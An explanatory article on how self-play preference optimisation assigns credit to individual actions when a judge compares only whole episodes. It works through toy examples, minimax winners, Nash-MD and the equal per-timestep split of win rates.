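# Credit assignment from end-of-episode preferences in self-play preference optimisation

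## What is the problem when a preference arrives only at the end of an episode?

Self-play preference optimisation is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for tasks where a person, or a model standing in for one, can judge which of two attempts went better, whether or not a numerical measure of success exists. The program makes several attempts, a judge compares them in pairs, and training makes the behaviour in the winning attempts more likely. An attempt may contain hundreds of decisions, but the judge compares only whole attempts. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision contributed to the outcome.

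### Policies, episodes and win rates

The vocabulary comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a beginners' course, defines most of it. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as a robot's joint angles and velocities or the text of a conversation so far. An action is what the program does next, such as a motor command, a turn in a dialogue, or a single token (a word or a piece of a word, which a language model produces one at a time). Each action takes one timestep. The policy is the rule that selects actions. In most of the work discussed here, it selects them randomly, with a probability for each possible action in each state, and training adjusts those probabilities. An episode, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete run of the policy, a sequence of H states and actions.

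In the standard setting, the environment also returns a reward, a number that measures how good the current situation is. The learner tries to maximise the sum of rewards over an episode, called the return.

Preference-based methods replace the reward with a preference function P(x, y), which maps two complete episodes to a number between −1 and 1. Swamy and colleagues define it as twice the probability that the judge prefers x to y, minus one. A value of 1 means x always wins, −1 means it always loses, and 0 means the judge prefers each equally often. Swapping the episodes flips the sign, so P(x, y) = −P(y, x), and an episode compared with itself scores 0.

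A preference compares two episodes, but a learning algorithm needs a number for each one. In self-play, the policy generates both the episode being judged and the episodes it competes against, and the average of P(x, y) over those opponents gives the win rate of x, where 0 means as many wins as losses. In practice, Swamy and colleagues keep a queue of recent episodes, typically 10 to 100, and score each new episode against the queue. The win rate replaces the return, and repeated training on it leads towards a minimax winner, a policy (possibly randomised) that no other policy beats on average.

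### Why judges compare whole episodes

The worth of an early action may show only later, which is a problem for the simpler approach of having the judge rate every action as it happens. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), who trained language models on comparisons of complete conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price. The opening looks like a mistake on its own, but it can be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale. In their other example, a chatbot lacks the information to answer a question well. Users usually want a direct answer, but here a clarifying question may serve better, and a rater cannot tell which is better without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does with the reply. Lang and colleagues conclude that collecting preferences on intermediate actions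 could introduce "destructive biases", because the quality of an action can change dramatically with the actions that follow it.

Some requirements also apply to an episode as a whole rather than to any particular action. In one of the control experiments by Swamy and colleagues, the policy had to maximise its reward while keeping its total reward for the last quarter of the episode below a limit. The policy could exceed that limit even if no single action in that quarter was harmful on its own.

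The argument from the seller and the chatbot applies only to a rater who judges a turn before the rest of the conversation exists. A rater who has seen both finished conversations could still say which went better from the fifth turn onward. Still, the argument establishes that the most natural judgement to ask for, and often the only one available, comes at the end of the episode.

### A task with two steps

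Suppose an episode has two steps, with a choice between A and B at step 1 and between C and D at step 2. Choosing A earns 3 points, choosing C earns 1, and B and D earn nothing. A judge compares two episodes and always prefers the one with the higher total. The learner observes only which episode won, not the points.

Suppose the policy is uniform, so it picks each option with probability one half. Each of the four possible episodes, AC, AD, BC and BD, then occurs a quarter of the time, both as the episode being judged and as the opponent. The table gives the result of every comparison. An episode's win rate is the average of the four results in its row.

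| Episode | Hidden score | against AC | against AD | against BC | against BD | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| AD | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| BC | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1/4 = −0.25 |
| BD | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3/4 = −0.75 |

Now take the episode AC, with its win rate of 0.75. How much of that does A deserve, and how much C?

The hidden score suggests a ratio of three to one between A and C, but the learner cannot recover that ratio from the comparisons. If A were worth 30 points, or 1.1, the four episodes would stay in the same order, so only the hidden scores in the table would change. The comparisons do show that A matters more than C, because AD beats BC. Any finer division of the credit depends on the learner's method, and different methods divide it differently.

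### Why one number for many actions makes learning noisy

The most direct way to train on a win rate is the policy gradient. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same course, derives its simplest form. The learner runs an episode, then updates the policy's parameters by the sum over timesteps of ∇ log π(a | s) · R. Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action taken in state s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more likely, and R is the return of the whole episode, in this case the win rate. The update makes every action in the episode more likely if R is positive and less likely if R is negative.

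In the two-step task, this rule often changes the step 2 probabilities in the wrong direction. An update on episode AD has a weight of 0.25, so it makes D more likely, although D is the worse choice at step 2. An update on BC has a weight of −0.25, so it makes the better choice, C, less likely. These errors cancel on average. Half of the episodes that contain C also contain A and give C a weight of 0.75, while the other half contain B and give it −0.25. The mean weight is therefore 0.25 for C and, by the same calculation, −0.25 for D, so both have the right sign. But the weight on C has a standard deviation of 0.5, twice its mean, and all of that spread comes from the choice between A and B at step 1, which C does not affect.

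Longer episodes make the problem worse. Suppose an episode has 100 independent, equally important decisions, each with a good and a bad option, and the policy is uniform. Making the good choice at one timestep raises the episode's expected win rate to about 0.06, but the other 99 decisions make the win rate vary between episodes with a standard deviation of nearly 0.6. The learner would have to average over roughly 100 episodes containing that choice to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, and in this example that number grows in proportion to episode length. This assumes an exact win rate, and estimating it from a handful of opponents adds more noise. In real tasks, decisions are seldom equally important. Where two or three decisions settle the outcome, their effects are easier to detect and the rest hardly matter.

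The standard remedy in ordinary reinforcement learning is to weight each action by its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that timestep to the end of the episode. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so, as OpenAI explains, including them adds noise to the update without changing it on average. If the learner saw the hidden points after each action in the two-step task, the reward-to-go at step 2 would be 1 for C and 0 for D whatever happened at step 1, and the weight on C would no longer vary between episodes.

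Using the reward-to-go does not help when the preference arrives at the end of an episode. The only reward comes after the last action, so there is no earlier reward to leave out, and the reward-to-go is the same from step 1 as from step 2 (0.75 for AC). One score per episode and one score per action can both favour the same final policy, but a score per action lets the learner separate the effect of a decision from what preceded it. With a score per episode, the two stay mixed until they are averaged apart over many episodes. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own method, writing that without a reward for each timestep, little remains besides "notoriously high variance REINFORCE-style policy gradients". REINFORCE is the classic algorithm of the kind just described.

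### Critics, bootstrapping and advantage

The other standard remedy is a critic, a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given state or state-action pair. Subtracting the critic's estimate for the state from the weight on an action leaves the average update unchanged and can remove much of the noise. The result estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state.

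In the two-step task, the uniform policy reaches a win rate of 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability after A, so the value of that state is 0.5. The value after B is −0.5. The value at the start is 0, since a policy cannot have a positive win rate against itself. The advantage of C is therefore 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 after A and −0.25 − (−0.5) = 0.25 after B. The advantage of A is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A critic with these values and access to the choice made at step 1 gives C the same positive credit every time. It gives A twice as much credit as C, not three times as much, because it measures effects on the win rate against the current policy rather than hidden points. The figures would differ against a different policy.

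But the learner has to estimate these values from the same final preferences. It can wait until each episode ends and fit the critic to the result, which brings back the noise of the whole episode. The alternative is bootstrapping, which Packt's textbook chapter *TD learning* describes as building an estimate on a previously learned estimate without waiting for the episode to end. Bootstrapping uses the fact that the value of a state equals the reward expected at the next step plus the value of the state that follows. This reduces noise. But it makes the learning target depend on the learner's own current estimates (McGill University lecture slides, 2022). When every reward before the last step is zero, the targets depend almost entirely on those estimates. In a 100-step episode with one-step bootstrapping, only the final estimate is trained toward an observed preference, while the other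 99 are each trained toward another estimate.

### How long the episodes are

Language models have made the question more pressing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF Book) describes the usual arrangement, in which one number scores a whole response and the unit of optimisation is the response, not the token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models covering work up to July 2026, puts responses at about 500 tokens for easy mathematics and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents, language models that call tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, run for 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens.

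Several widely used algorithms give every token in an episode the same advantage. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter episodes. For agents it becomes steadily less informative, because one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang's survey deals mostly with rewards for correct answers or completed tasks, not with preferences, but the same difficulty applies because a win rate is also a single number that arrives at the end.

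### The candidate answers

For the episode AC, the equal split that Swamy and colleagues use in their experiments gives A and C the same credit, 0.375 each. A value function instead credits each action with the result the policy can expect after it. Lang and colleagues estimate one such function, the preference-based Q-function, which is the expected final preference against an opponent policy given the current state and action. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, collects more comparisons, each a judgement of which episode went better from a given timestep onward, so that C can earn credit for beating D whatever happened at step 1. A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour so that differences in score predict the preferences. When it scores single timesteps, it gives A and C separate scores. For language models, reward redistribution divides the score of a response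 among its tokens, for instance by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among those who produced it.

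## How does self-play turn comparisons of episodes into a reward?

In the two-step task, each episode's win rate came from comparisons with a policy that chose at random. Training changes that policy and therefore the win rates, so it is not obvious that learning to increase them leads to a good policy. Self-play is guaranteed to lead to one, but the guarantee depends on defining the best policy using comparisons alone.

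### The minimax winner

With a numerical reward, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. The natural counterpart for comparisons is a policy that beats every other policy head to head, called a Condorcet winner. In the two-step task, this is the policy that always chooses A and then C. But a Condorcet winner doesn't always exist, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a game without one.

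| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Cycles of this kind can arise even when every judge is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people score three responses. The first person gives them 2, 1 and 3 points, the second 4, 6 and 5, and the third 9, 8 and 7. Each person has a clear ranking, but two of the three prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. A judge drawn at random from this group produces a rock-paper-scissors game with 1/3 in place of 1 in the table.

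Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, dealt with the missing winner by letting the learner randomise. In the dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two actions, observes which one wins, and tries to find the best. One application is web search, where an engine can mix two candidate rankings of documents on one page and infer from the user's response which ranking was better. Dudík and colleagues called their solution the von Neumann winner, but it is the same as the minimax winner, a name that Swamy and colleagues take from social choice theory. It is the p that solves

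max over p of ( min over q of P(p, q) ),

where p and q are probability distributions over policies, and P(p, q) is the average of the preference function when one episode comes from p and the other from q. For each candidate p, the inner minimum finds the opponent that does best against it. The outer maximum then picks the candidate whose worst result is least bad.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose p picks rock with probability r, paper with probability w and scissors with probability s. An opponent who always plays paper gains r − s per game on average. Always playing rock gains s − w, and always playing scissors gains w − r. These three gains add to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can exploit p. All three are zero only when r = w = s = 1/3, so the even mixture is the only minimax winner. Against a player who picks rock 40% of the time and the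 others 30% each, always playing paper gains 0.1 per game on average.

The same reasoning applies to any preference function over a finite set of options. Swapping the two sides flips the sign of the result, so neither side has an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some mixture never does worse than zero on average. The mixture can be uneven, as in an example from Swamy and colleagues where a beats b by 0.4, b beats c by 1, and c beats a by 1. The minimax winner there picks a and b with probability 5/12 each and c with probability 1/6. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only minimax winner.

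### One learner in place of two

The usual way to find a minimax winner is to train two learners against each other. Dudík and colleagues did this with two copies of a bandit algorithm, an approach known as sparring. Sparring is unattractive for large neural networks because two models take up twice the memory and adversarial training is known to be unstable. The main theoretical result of Swamy and colleagues is that a single learner can find a minimax winner.

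Their argument uses the notion of regret, which compares a learner's losses over T rounds with those of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

Reg(T) = Σ ℓₜ(pₜ) − min over p of Σ ℓₜ(p).

Here pₜ is the learner's choice in round t and ℓₜ is the loss function for that round. An algorithm is no-regret if Reg(T)/T approaches zero for every sequence of losses. Gradient descent with a suitable step size has this property, as does Hedge, which multiplies each option's probability by an exponential function of its reward. In self-play, the loss of a candidate p in round t is −P(p, pₜ), the negative of its average result against the current policy.

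Imagine two learners that run the same algorithm from the same starting policy. The first one's loss for a candidate is minus the candidate's result against the second learner, and the second one's loss is minus the candidate's result against the first. Since the learners are identical at the start, these are the same loss function. The same algorithm with the same losses produces the same next policy, so the learners are still identical in round 2, and by induction in every later round. The second learner is then redundant, because a single learner that plays against its own current policy goes through exactly the same sequence. (If the algorithm is randomised, the two copies have to share their random numbers.)

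The learner's loss is zero in every round, because P(pₜ, pₜ) = 0. The regret is therefore the total that the best fixed policy would have won against p₁, …, p_T. Dividing that total by T gives the margin by which this policy beats the average of the T policies, so no policy beats the average by more than Reg(T)/T. Swamy and colleagues call the average a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate minimax winner. The factor of two appears because their definition adds together what a challenger could gain on each side of the game.

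For most no-regret algorithms this margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Swamy and colleagues also bound the error of a multi-step version that runs Hedge separately at every possible history of the episode. After T updates, the average policy is an 8H√(log|A|/T)-approximate minimax winner, where H is the episode length and |A| is the number of available actions. With two actions and a target error of 0.1, the bound gives about 18,000 updates for episodes of 2 steps and about 44 million for episodes of 100, because the number grows with the square of the episode length. These are worst-case figures, and real training may need far fewer updates. The error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/T, when one policy beats all the others by a clear margin and no preference among the rest exceeds that margin.

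The theorem also assumes that the learner has access to every policy's expected result against the current one. In practice, the learner observes one comparison between two sampled policies. Swamy and colleagues extend the theorem to this case, for a finite set of policies, by dividing each policy's observed result by the probability of sampling that policy. This gives more weight to results from rarely sampled policies, which makes the estimate correct on average. The 1/√T rate still holds, up to logarithmic factors.

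### The average policy and the final one

The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, which can be quite different from the final policy. Using that average would mean storing every policy and picking one at random before each episode.

Against the player who picks rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each, paper has a win rate of 0.1, rock 0 and scissors −0.1, so self-play shifts probability towards paper. Once paper is common, scissors wins more often, and once scissors is common, rock does. The policy can keep circling the even mixture without settling on it. Swamy and colleagues produced a similar pattern with a simulated four-legged robot. They arranged the preferences in a cycle, so that an episode lost to any episode ending in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. During training, the robot's final position moved in full circles around the starting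 point. On average this resembled the minimax winner, which spreads its end points evenly over all directions, but at any given moment the robot favoured one direction, and a policy one slice ahead would have beaten it.

The practical version of their algorithm returns the single policy that performs best on validation data. This is sensible when one policy is clearly best, as in most of their control tasks, but the theorem guarantees nothing about any single policy when preferences are cyclic.

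Munos and colleagues designed their algorithm, Nash-MD, so that the final policy itself converges. The main change is that the current policy π competes against a blend of itself and a reference policy μ, normally the language model before preference training. The blend gives each response y a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β, where β sets the weight of the reference. If the current policy picks rock 80% of the time, the reference is uniform and β is 0.5, the opponent picks rock about 59% of the time and the others about 21% each. Each update also starts from this blend instead of from π, which repeatedly pulls the policy towards the reference and damps the circling. Munos and colleagues prove that, for a suitable schedule of step sizes, the distance between the final policy and its target falls in proportion to 1/T. Nash-MD doesn't need to store past policies, which saves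 considerable storage with large language models.

But the target is now the equilibrium of a game in which each side is penalised, with strength τ, for departing from the reference, rather than the minimax winner of the original preferences. Suppose a judge always prefers one of two responses and the reference picks each half the time. The minimax winner always gives the preferred response, but with τ = 0.25 the equilibrium of the penalised game gives it only 88% of the time. The penalty is useful because a learned preference model is likely to be less accurate on responses unlike those in its training data.

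Munos and colleagues tried several values of β on a summarisation task and had a large language model judge the finished policies. Nash-MD with β = 0.125 beat plain self-play in 59% of comparisons and a policy trained only against the reference in 84%. With β = 0.25, it beat plain self-play in 50.4%, practically a tie. The researchers did not tune the methods individually, and they present the experiment as an illustration, not as evidence that one method is superior.

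### A reward that changes with the policy

Unlike an ordinary reward function, a win rate depends on the current policy as well as the episode, so the reward for the same episode changes during training. Suppose training on the two-step task has raised the probability of A to 0.9, while C and D are still equally likely. The win rates of all four episodes fall, but not by the same amount.

| Episode | Win rate, uniform policy | Win rate when A has probability 0.9 |
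|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| AD | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| BC | −0.25 | −0.85 |
| BD | −0.75 | −0.95 |

Episode AD used to earn a positive reward because it contained A. Now nearly every opponent also contains A, and AD earns a negative reward because it contains D. The gap between AC and AD has grown from 0.5 to 0.9. The first decision also adds less noise to the credit for the second. The mean weight on C has risen from 0.25 to 0.41, and its standard deviation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.42. As the policy settles one decision, the remaining ones become easier to learn. Swamy and colleagues describe the win rate as a kind of curriculum for this reason, though in longer tasks the effect depends on the policy settling some decisions early.

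A changing reward also has drawbacks. At the start of training, when the policy is uniform, an option's win rate is its average result against all options, which voting theorists call its Borda score. Dudík and colleagues point out that duplicates can change which option has the highest Borda score. If rock-paper-scissors had a second, identical scissors option, the win rates against the uniform policy would be 0.25 for rock, 0 for each scissors option and −0.25 for paper. The first updates would favour rock only because scissors appears twice. The minimax winner avoids this problem because it still gives the two scissors options a third of the probability in total. The win rate at one point in training is therefore a weaker guide to quality than the averaged policy that the theorem describes.

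The learner treats the opponent as fixed when it computes an update. For tasks with a single decision, Yu proves that if each attempt in a group is scored against the others, the expected update follows the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. The copy must be frozen because a policy's win rate against itself is zero whatever its parameters, so there would be nothing to improve if both sides changed together.

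The learner can only estimate this reward from a sample of opponents. In Swamy and colleagues' control experiments, the opponents come from the queue of recent episodes, in which each new episode replaces the oldest. If the opponents are independent, the estimated reward of an evenly matched episode has a standard error of about 0.32 with a queue of 10 and 0.1 with a queue of 100. The longer queue also contains older episodes, which may no longer resemble those the current policy produces.

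Reusing old episodes saves simulation time but doesn't reduce the number of judgements, because each new episode must be compared with every episode in the queue. In the experiments where the judge preferred the episode with the higher reward, this took about a million comparisons. A program made them, but that would be too many for a human panel. For human judges, Swamy and colleagues suggest freezing the policy while collecting a batch of pairs, then having the whole batch labelled at once.

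A language model produces k responses to the same prompt, and the reward for each is its average result against the other k − 1. A queue does not work for language models because responses to different prompts cannot sensibly compete. With four responses, the judge makes six comparisons, and a response that wins two of its three earns 1/3. With two responses, the reward is the result of a single comparison. Swamy and colleagues describe this version but did not test it. They note the drawback that a win rate requires at least two responses, whereas a reward model can score one by itself.

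### Winning often and scoring well

A win rate measures how often an episode wins, but not by how much. In Yu's example, a safe option always yields 0, while a risky option yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so its mean is −1.1. A judge who always prefers the higher number chooses the risky option nine times out of ten, so its win rate against the safe one is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the current policy picks the risky option with probability q, that option's win rate against the policy is 0.8(1 − q) and the safe option's is −0.8q. The risky option is ahead by 0.8 for every q, so self-play moves towards always choosing it. Changing −20 to −2,000 would lower the mean to −199.1 without changing any win rate.

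A win rate does not record how bad each loss was, so no way of dividing it among the timesteps can show that one of the losses was disastrous.

When each action has a fixed outcome, this does no harm in the long run, because the ranking alone identifies the best action. Yu proves that in this case the only stable policies are the optimal ones. The problem arises when outcomes are random, and it also affects methods that use numerical scores. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for language models, scores a group of attempts, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In simulations by Yu, it converged on the option with the lower mean in all 20 runs. A score of −20 inflates its group's standard deviation, so dividing by it leaves that score counting for little more than an ordinary loss. The same method without the division chose the safe option.

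A defender of win rates can reply that the comparison data never contained magnitudes. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) formalise this argument as a theorem in *Preference learning made easy*. They consider every way of scoring a generative model from comparisons and impose two requirements. For a single prompt, a single response and a single opposing response, the score must rise with the probability that judges prefer the first response. For a mixture of models, prompts or opponents, the score must be the weighted average of the scores of the parts. The only scores that meet both requirements are averages of h(p), where p is the probability of being preferred and h is some increasing function. The ordinary win rate is the simplest of these.

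Average reward, the usual objective when a learner has a reward model, qualifies only under an extra assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. This model assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the difference between two scores determines the probability that judges prefer one response to the other. For example, if judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. How often judges disagree determines the size of the gap between scores. In the example with the safe and risky options, the judge always prefers 0 to −20 and would also always prefer 0 to −0.1, so there is no disagreement from which to estimate the size of either gap.

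The reply is correct about what the data contain, but a loss of 20 still matters to whoever bears it. If magnitudes matter, the judge has to compare something that reveals them. Suppose the judge sees ten outcomes of each option side by side and prefers the larger total. The risky option now loses whenever any of its ten outcomes is −20, which happens 65% of the time, so its win rate minus its loss rate drops from 0.8 to −0.3.

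The two objectives can disagree even if the magnitudes are reliable. Munos and colleagues give an example where the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly and three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2. The learner must choose between always giving the third response and a mixture that gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third. The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but the third response wins slightly more than half of the comparisons between them. The conflict arises because the learner cannot always give the second response, which is best by either measure. They note that a strong penalty for leaving the reference policy can impose a similar restriction.

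Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to averaging over opponents, because a response that half the judges love and half detest can have the same expected win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with a risk measure, a formula from mathematical finance that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and prove that a single learner playing against itself can still find the equilibrium. In their language-model experiments, safety improved without a statistically significant fall in the win rate. The risk measure helps when a policy does badly against particular opponents or with particular groups of judges. It does not recover the size of a win or loss, because it works on preference probabilities, and a guaranteed loss has the same probability whether the margin was 1 or 20.

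## What happens when the win rate is split equally over timesteps?

Self-play produces one win rate per episode, but most standard reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to use a reward at every timestep. Swamy and colleagues supply these rewards with the simplest rule, giving each of an episode's H timesteps the win rate divided by H. This leaves the best policy unchanged and seems to make learning faster, but it also changes how much each decision counts during training.

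### The algorithm

The practical version of the method needs a preference function, a queue size B, a fixed number of updates and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

1. Run the initial policy B times to fill the queue with episodes.
2. Run the current policy once to produce a new episode.
3. Compare the new episode with each of the B episodes in the queue. The average result is its win rate r.
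4. Give every timestep of the new episode the reward r/H.
5. Pass the states, actions and rewards to the reinforcement learning algorithm, which updates the policy.
6. Remove the oldest episode from the queue, add the new one and go back to step 2.

Only the third and fourth steps differ from ordinary training, so the method works with existing software. For tasks with discrete actions, Swamy and colleagues use PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. For continuous control they use SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), which stores past timesteps in a replay buffer, trains a critic on random samples from it, and adds a bonus for random behaviour.

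In the two-step task, if the queue holds each of the four episodes once, A and C each receive 0.375 in episode AC, while B and C each receive −0.125 in episode BC.

### What the lemma proves

Swamy and colleagues justify the rule with a short lemma. If a reward r(ξ) for a whole episode ξ is split so that each of the H timesteps gets r(ξ)/H, the policies with the highest expected sum of shares are exactly those with the highest expected r(ξ). This holds for any r because the shares add up to r(ξ) in every episode, so the split doesn't change any policy's expected total.

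The proof depends only on the sum of the shares, so it would also work for a rule that gave the whole win rate to the first timestep or to one picked at random. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) had already proved more generally that any redistribution that preserves the total of every episode keeps the same optimal policies. The lemma therefore guarantees that the target is right, but not that a learner will reach it quickly or reliably.

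Swamy and colleagues warn that the split can cause problems for a critic that takes only the current state as input, because the reward is not Markovian (it depends on more than the current state and action). C earns 0.375 after A and −0.125 after B, and a critic that isn't given the first choice cannot predict which reward C will earn. They still report that the split "significantly speeds up policy search", but none of the experiments in their appendix compares training with and without it. Earlier work on ordinary rewards provides better evidence for this claim.

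### An older idea

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, studied tasks where the learner receives its whole return at the end of the episode. They replaced that return with a "guidance reward" for each state-action pair, defined as the average return of all past episodes that contain the pair. They describe this as uniform credit assignment, a neutral choice when we don't know which actions mattered. In their version of SAC, each timestep in the replay buffer gets its episode's return, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Swamy and colleagues' algorithm does almost the same thing with win rates.

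Gangwani and colleagues trained TD3, another algorithm with a critic, on two simulated walking tasks. Replacing the end-of-episode reward with the guidance reward raised its score from 235 to 2,981 for a one-legged hopper and from −123 to 6,844 for a two-legged runner. Standard techniques for carrying rewards back over several steps did not help SAC much. It reached at most 626 on the hopper and stayed below zero on the runner. In a task where a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole, SAC scored 104 with the end-of-episode reward, barely above the 90 of a random policy, and 160 with the guidance reward. Each figure is an average over five runs. These tests used numerical returns rather than win rates, but both pose the same difficulty of a single reward after the last action.

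### Discounting

Part of the explanation is the discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γ^k. Discounting makes critics easier to train. Swamy and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and one-step bootstrapping in their control experiments, but they don't calculate how discounting interacts with the split. Unless a source is named, the calculations below apply the definition of the split and don't come from the papers.

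Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, the limit in the walking tasks. A reward given at the end counts toward the first action with a weight of 0.99^999, or about 0.00004. Splitting the win rate equally over the steps raises that weight to (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^999)/1,000, or about 0.1, which is more than 2,000 times as large.

| Timestep of the action | Weight if the reward comes at the end | Weight under the equal split |
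|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 | 0.100 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.099 |
| 900 | 0.37 | 0.064 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |

When the reward comes only at the end, only the last few hundred actions receive a noticeable signal. Splitting it equally over timesteps gives nearly equal weight to most of the episode and very little to the final steps. A bootstrapped critic also no longer has to pass the final reward back through 999 successive estimates to reach the start of the episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct such a critic can grow exponentially with the reward's delay.

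The last rows of the table depend on how the software handles a time limit. If it treats step 1,000 as a true ending, the critic predicts no further reward, and the last action is credited with only its own share. Many implementations instead bootstrap past the limit, because the robot could have kept walking. The critic's estimates then include shares that continue forever, which total 1/(1,000 × 0.01) = 0.1 of the win rate at every timestep, including the last, provided the later states predict a similar win rate. Bootstrapping past the limit does not bring a reward given at the end any closer to the first action.

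### Later decisions receive less credit

Without discounting, an equal split can make reward-to-go miss part of an action's effect, while a single reward at the end does not. Most algorithms weight an action by its reward-to-go, which is valid only if the action cannot affect earlier rewards. Under the split, the choice between C and D at step 2 changes the episode's win rate, and so also changes the reward at step 1. The reward-to-go from step 2 leaves out that change.

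At step h, H − h + 1 shares remain. The expected credit for an action a after a history φ is therefore

((H − h + 1)/H) · E[r(ξ) | φ, a],

where the second factor is the credit it would get from an undivided win rate at the end. The first action receives full credit, an action halfway through about half, and the last action 1/H. In the two-step task, A still beats B by 1.0, but C beats D by only 0.25 where the undivided win rate gives 0.5.

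The first factor is positive and the same for all actions at a given timestep, so it doesn't change which action looks best after a given history. If the policy has separate parameters for every history, the split amounts to a lower learning rate for later decisions. But a neural network shares parameters across timesteps, so the balance between timesteps affects what it learns.

For example, a policy might press a button with probability p at each of two steps without being able to tell the steps apart. Pressing at step 1 raises the expected win rate by 0.4, and pressing at step 2 lowers it by 0.6. Pressing at both steps therefore lowers it by 0.2, so the policy should learn to stop pressing. With the equal split and reward-to-go, the effect at step 2 is halved, so the total is 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 and training raises p. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because the best policy is still never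 to press, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the win rate. Weighting every action by the full win rate would avoid the error but add noise. Multiplying the credit at step h by H/(H − h + 1) would also avoid the error.

A fixed bonus for randomness causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a learner maximises its expected credit plus 0.25 times the entropy (randomness) of its choice. With a credit gap of 0.5 between C and D, it does best by picking C 88% of the time. When the split reduces the gap to 0.25, that falls to 73%. SAC can adjust the size of the bonus automatically, but Swamy and colleagues kept it fixed in their experiment with the four-legged robot because that policy had to stay random.

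### When the state hides the past

So far the learner has had access to the full history of the episode. In practice, a robot's state contains joint angles and velocities but not how well the robot did earlier. In the two-step task, suppose the second state looks the same after A and after B, and the learner trains a bootstrapped critic without discounting. Under the uniform policy, the critic gives this state a value of 0.

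If the reward comes at the end, A and B both earn nothing immediately and lead to the same state with the same value, so the critic cannot distinguish them, although A is the more important choice. Under the split, A earns an immediate share of 0.375 or 0.125, depending on what follows, for an average of 0.25. B averages −0.25, so the learner can now rank A above B.

| Information at step 2 | Timing of the reward | Credit of A minus B | Credit of C minus D |
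|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | At the end | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Full history | Split equally | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| First action hidden | At the end | 0 | 0.5 |
| First action hidden | Split equally | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last row restores the right balance. Both gaps are half their size in the first row, because the hidden state prevents later shares from adding to the credit for the first action. This probably largely explains why the split works so well on control tasks. With an end-of-episode reward, the critic must predict a total from a state that contains no record of it, while the split attaches some of the information directly to each action.

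The drawback of an equal split is that an action's credit depends on what else happened in the episodes that contain it. Suppose the replay buffer holds equal numbers of two episodes, BC from an older policy and AD from a newer one. C always appears with B and receives −0.125, while D always appears with A and receives 0.125. The critic therefore rates D above C, although C is better after either first choice. This critic would make the same mistake if the reward came only at the end. Fresh data would correct the mistake if the policy chooses independently at the two steps. Giving the critic the history as input would also correct it.

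Old data cause another problem specific to the split. A bootstrapped critic normally evaluates an early action by assuming that the current policy takes over afterwards, so an older policy's later mistakes don't count against that action. But the early action's share is a fraction of the old episode's result, which includes those mistakes.

Gangwani and colleagues use a small example to show how guidance rewards depend on the data. The learner picks a₁ or a₂, then a₃ or a₄. The sequence a₁a₄ returns 3 and the other three sequences return 1. If all four are equally common in the data, a₁ and a₄ have guidance rewards of 2, and a₂ and a₃ have 1, so the learner finds the best sequence. If high-return sequences are more common in the data, the advantage of a₁ and a₄ grows.

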